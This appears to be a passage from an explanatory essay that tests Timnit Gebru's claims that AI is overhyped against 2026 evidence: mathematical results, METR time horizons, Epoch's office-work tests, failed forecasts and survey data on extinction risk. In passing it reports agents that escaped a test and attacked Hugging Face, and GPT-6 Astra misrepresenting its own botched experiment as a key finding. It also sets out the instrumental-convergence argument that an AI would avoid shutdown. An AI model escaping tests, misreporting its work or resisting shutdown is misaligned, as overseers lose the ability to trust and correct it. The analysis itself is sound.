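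OpenAI's public reply to Bonta did refer to "misaligned model activity", the kind of phrase that Nguyen and colleagues dislike. But by Farrell's account, its spokesman's main complaint was that California had singled out the company when rivals had faced similar problems. He did not argue that the agents were responsible instead of OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues also list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Gebru has long wanted officials to use existing laws against AI companies, and many of them began to do so while newspapers were reporting heavily on rogue agents.

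Companies also have more ordinary ways to shift blame, even if nobody thinks software has a mind. Anthropic could blame Irregular, which built the misconfigured tests, though Anthropic has promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A developer can also blame its customers. The Paper asked Gebru about American press reports that a US military patrol had nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship because of a false AI-generated report that it was carrying nuclear material. She thought a company should answer for misleading advertising or for selling a system for work it can't do reliably, and that people who prepare a major operation based on unchecked AI output share the responsibility. A court would have to divide the blame between them, and a contract that makes the customer responsible for checking every output might protect the developer better than talk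 of a rogue machine.

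## Whether AI is as capable as the companies say

Gebru complains that companies sell unreliable systems as all-knowing. Her complaint is partly about what the systems can do, and the accuracy of that part depends on when someone tests them, because a promise that was absurd in 2021 may since have come true.

### What *Stochastic Parrots* argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that preceded Gebru's departure from Google, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They began with environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure, which searched through many possible designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm from such models when nobody was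 building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender and colleagues also argued that collecting more text does not mean including a wider range of people. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries, and developers' filters then exclude more people. On the podcast Reimagining the Internet, Gebru gave the example of keyword filters that threw out websites for queer people. Bender and colleagues therefore recommended gathering only as much text as a team could document.

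"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for its argument about meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. On this account, a language model learns which forms tend to go together and combines them "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability.

People who read a sentence automatically imagine that someone wrote it to tell them something, so they supply the missing meaning even when a program produced it. Bender and colleagues described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent software can make such errors harder to notice, because people tend to take clumsy wording as a sign of error.

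### Understanding and performance

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that language models had already "bulldozed" many tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues objected that high scores did not show understanding, since the models could exploit accidental clues in the questions. The paper hardly predicts that language models will always be bad at difficult tasks, though people often cite it for that claim.

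"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, says that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But this doesn't rule anything out until someone says which tasks those are. Mathematical proof may well be one of them, because a computer can check every step by rule without knowing what a number is. If a program proves a great theorem, a defender of the paper can reply that the proof only required manipulating form. The program may still lack understanding, but that gives no reason to expect it to fail at the next task, which might be breaking into a bank's computers and taking customers' money. The customers' loss would be the same whether or not the program understood what money was.

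The models have also changed. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A model trained this way has learned from whether its programs ran as well as from text people wrote. That doesn't prove it understands anything, but "parrot" describes it less accurately than it described the models of 2021.

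Gebru complains that researchers test models on material already used to train them. Companies do not disclose the training material, which may include much of the internet, so a model that passes a law exam may have seen the questions. On the podcast Reimagining the Internet, she mentioned a manuscript claiming that ChatGPT could pass MIT exams. Other researchers soon debunked it. She also saw no scientific basis for claims that models were gaining abilities nobody had trained them to have. Her objection to exam scores was a good one, but it can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, because there was no answer on the internet to memorise.

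### Problems nobody had solved

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to set *n* switches on or off so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis was that in the worst case it always remains at least some fixed fraction of *n*:

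time needed ≥ 2^(δn), for some δ greater than 0

The new algorithm needs only 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) divided by *n* approaches zero as *n* grows. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer can check OpenAI's proof line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found its core without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

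In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That month Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

An earlier result, an attack on HAWK, has more to do with danger. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, for example, that would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of more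 than a billion billion. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The attack endangered no one because nobody had deployed HAWK. But it substantiated a claim about how powerful AI is, two months after Bender had called such claims unsubstantiated.

### Twenty-seven hours, half the time

Proofs and broken ciphers show what models can do at their best. METR measures something closer to ordinary work. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the models. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In its simplest form the curve is:

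chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, after nearly five doublings, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

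The model would fail at half of all 27-hour jobs, though a manager who hears "27 hours" may expect it to finish any three days' work. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

The measurement has other weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. For the models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily. A tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ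 in speed, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between them would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for a 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The evidence that models are improving fast is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

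### Work that Epoch would send back

The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They called this "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

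GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would alarm anyone who planned to leave research to a machine. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

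In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than its predecessor had scored three weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it is roughly level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This gap is a good reason to distrust rankings based on benchmarks alone.

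"No model passed any task" also sounds worse for AI than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do, so the test will always show them failing. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. The test still shows what models can't do, which in late 2026 included a good deal of routine office work.

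OpenAI has published similar evidence about itself. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI released more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

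Both announcements can be true, because a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task "can" do it. But most people who hear that a company has built an automated intern will imagine one that usually finishes an afternoon's work.

The science fiction author Ramez Naam used the November figures to attack the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length predicted for the same models by extrapolating from METR's chart. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about twelve minutes.

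These ratios depend on Naam's reconstruction, which converts a general ability score into hours, so they are not a comparison with METR's direct measurements. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a way to tell whether they are finished, and a colleague's request often has neither.

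Anthropic has released less, although its claims may matter most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help competitors. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz concluded that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam concluded two weeks later that it was far behind.

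Mowshowitz and Naam were looking at different companies and different quantities. Both could be right about the present, because agents that need constant help can still double a laboratory's speed if they do enough of its routine work. Their predictions for next year conflict, and the redactions make it hard for anyone outside Anthropic to judge between them.

### Forecasts that missed

Companies and scientists have been wrong about AI many times. In 2016 Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train them. Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thinks that most predictions by people in AI have been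 wrong, and mocks Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Drug developers may be right to dismiss that forecast, but it is too early to judge it.

The Brier score is a fair way to judge forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an 80% chance to something that didn't happen scores 0.64, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04, so lower is better. The score penalizes misplaced confidence equally on both sides of the dispute. But it requires a date and a definite outcome, and most statements in this dispute have neither. For example, Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reported from the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "Greg says AGI is here", referring to Greg Brockman, but there was no agreed test that could have shown him to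 be wrong.

Sceptics have the same problem. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He was right that the systems would go on making things up, but the title now looks wrong. Newport wrote in September 2026 that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he gave no date, so nobody can check the claim. He also dismissed the idea of AI improving itself as a trope from the 1960s. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence against this, though doubling the speed of research is a long way from superintelligence.

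Numerical forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) admitted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, had not happened. By March 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of about twelve hours.

That estimate made a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, look too low. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) judged this "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but her January forecast looks more accurate than her correction.

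By this standard, Gebru's word "unreliable" holds up fairly well, because evidence from Epoch and OpenAI in late 2026 supports it. The suggestion that the companies are inventing their systems' power holds up badly, because models have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. The same models have misread their own failed experiments, and a description of AI that leaves out either fact will mislead people.

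### From capability to extinction

The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, accepts that the technology is very powerful. But in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he calls the idea that it will wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". These views are consistent because the argument for extinction requires more than a capable system. In the version where AI acts against its makers' wishes, the system must also pursue aims that conflict with human survival, people must be unable to stop or correct it, and it must have the means to kill everyone.

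The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. In an invented example, two people both think there is a 90% chance of extremely capable AI:

| Step, given the ones before it | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely capable AI exists | 90% | 90% |
| Its aims conflict with human survival | 40% | 70% |
| People cannot stop or correct it | 30% | 70% |
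| It has the means to kill everyone and uses them | 10% | 50% |
| Extinction by this route | about 1% | about 22% |

They agree completely about capability, but one thinks extinction is twenty times as likely as the other does. Better results in mathematics could bring their estimates closer, but only indirectly, through the connections between the steps. A more capable system would probably be better at hiding what it is doing and at getting weapons or money. The table also leaves out the possibility that people might deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, which would not require the AI to have aims of its own.

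The step about aims is the most disputed. The main argument among safety researchers, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that is still running and has plenty of resources. A system with a long-term aim would therefore tend to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. Kaplan describes the fear as one of machines that come alive, realise they are being exploited and rise up. Some people do imagine that, but instrumental convergence doesn't involve resentment or consciousness. Critics can reply that the argument assumes a system with stable long-term aims, which much useful software does not have.

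Ball says that OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, "had they been paying attention". An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to act, and a company racing its competitors may hesitate.

The evidence is thinnest on how AI could kill everyone. When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked, "That's all you've got?" The attack is evidence that models can get out of a test and that a company can fail to stop them. HAWK shows that a model can find weaknesses experts have missed. Neither shows how software would kill eight billion people, many of whom live far from any computer it could control. Defenders of the warnings can say that a chess novice can't predict how a grandmaster will win, only that the grandmaster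 will. But chess players start with equal pieces, and the disagreement about AI is partly about what resources it would start with.

### What researchers said when asked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed AI researchers about several of these steps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

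| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
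| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

"ML" stands for machine learning, and Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last two rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that people exaggerate the danger and that researchers should still be concerned about it.

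The industry researchers were the most likely to call the risks overstated, which would be surprising if fear were the industry's party line. But there were fewer than twenty of them. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests only seven people in that group rated the statements, and most of them came from a single fellowship. Because nine in ten people did not reply, the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common they are.

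Respondents who thought AI would remain a tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. They were less familiar with terms such as instrumental convergence. Field suggests that better explanations might therefore change minds, but the skepticism may have come first, since people who find an idea silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

Small differences in wording can change a survey's headline figure. Field cites an earlier survey by Grace's group in which roughly 40% of researchers gave *more than* a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. In the 2024 round, more than half gave *at least* 10%. Opinion may have shifted between the two, but 10% is a popular round number, and anyone who answered exactly that counts only in the second figure.

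A much lower number has circulated since April 2026, when Nature cited a survey in which 3% of respondents named extinction as their top worry. That survey asked a different question from Grace's, so both results can be right. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill politics with convincing lies. Asked for their top worry, all 100 might choose the lies. The survey result for extinction would then be 0%, even though every researcher saw a serious risk of it.

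Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still name it as their top worry, because nothing else would be as bad. A person's top worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and perhaps whether they feel able to do anything about it. The 3% figure is good evidence that most of those researchers would rather talk about something else first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.
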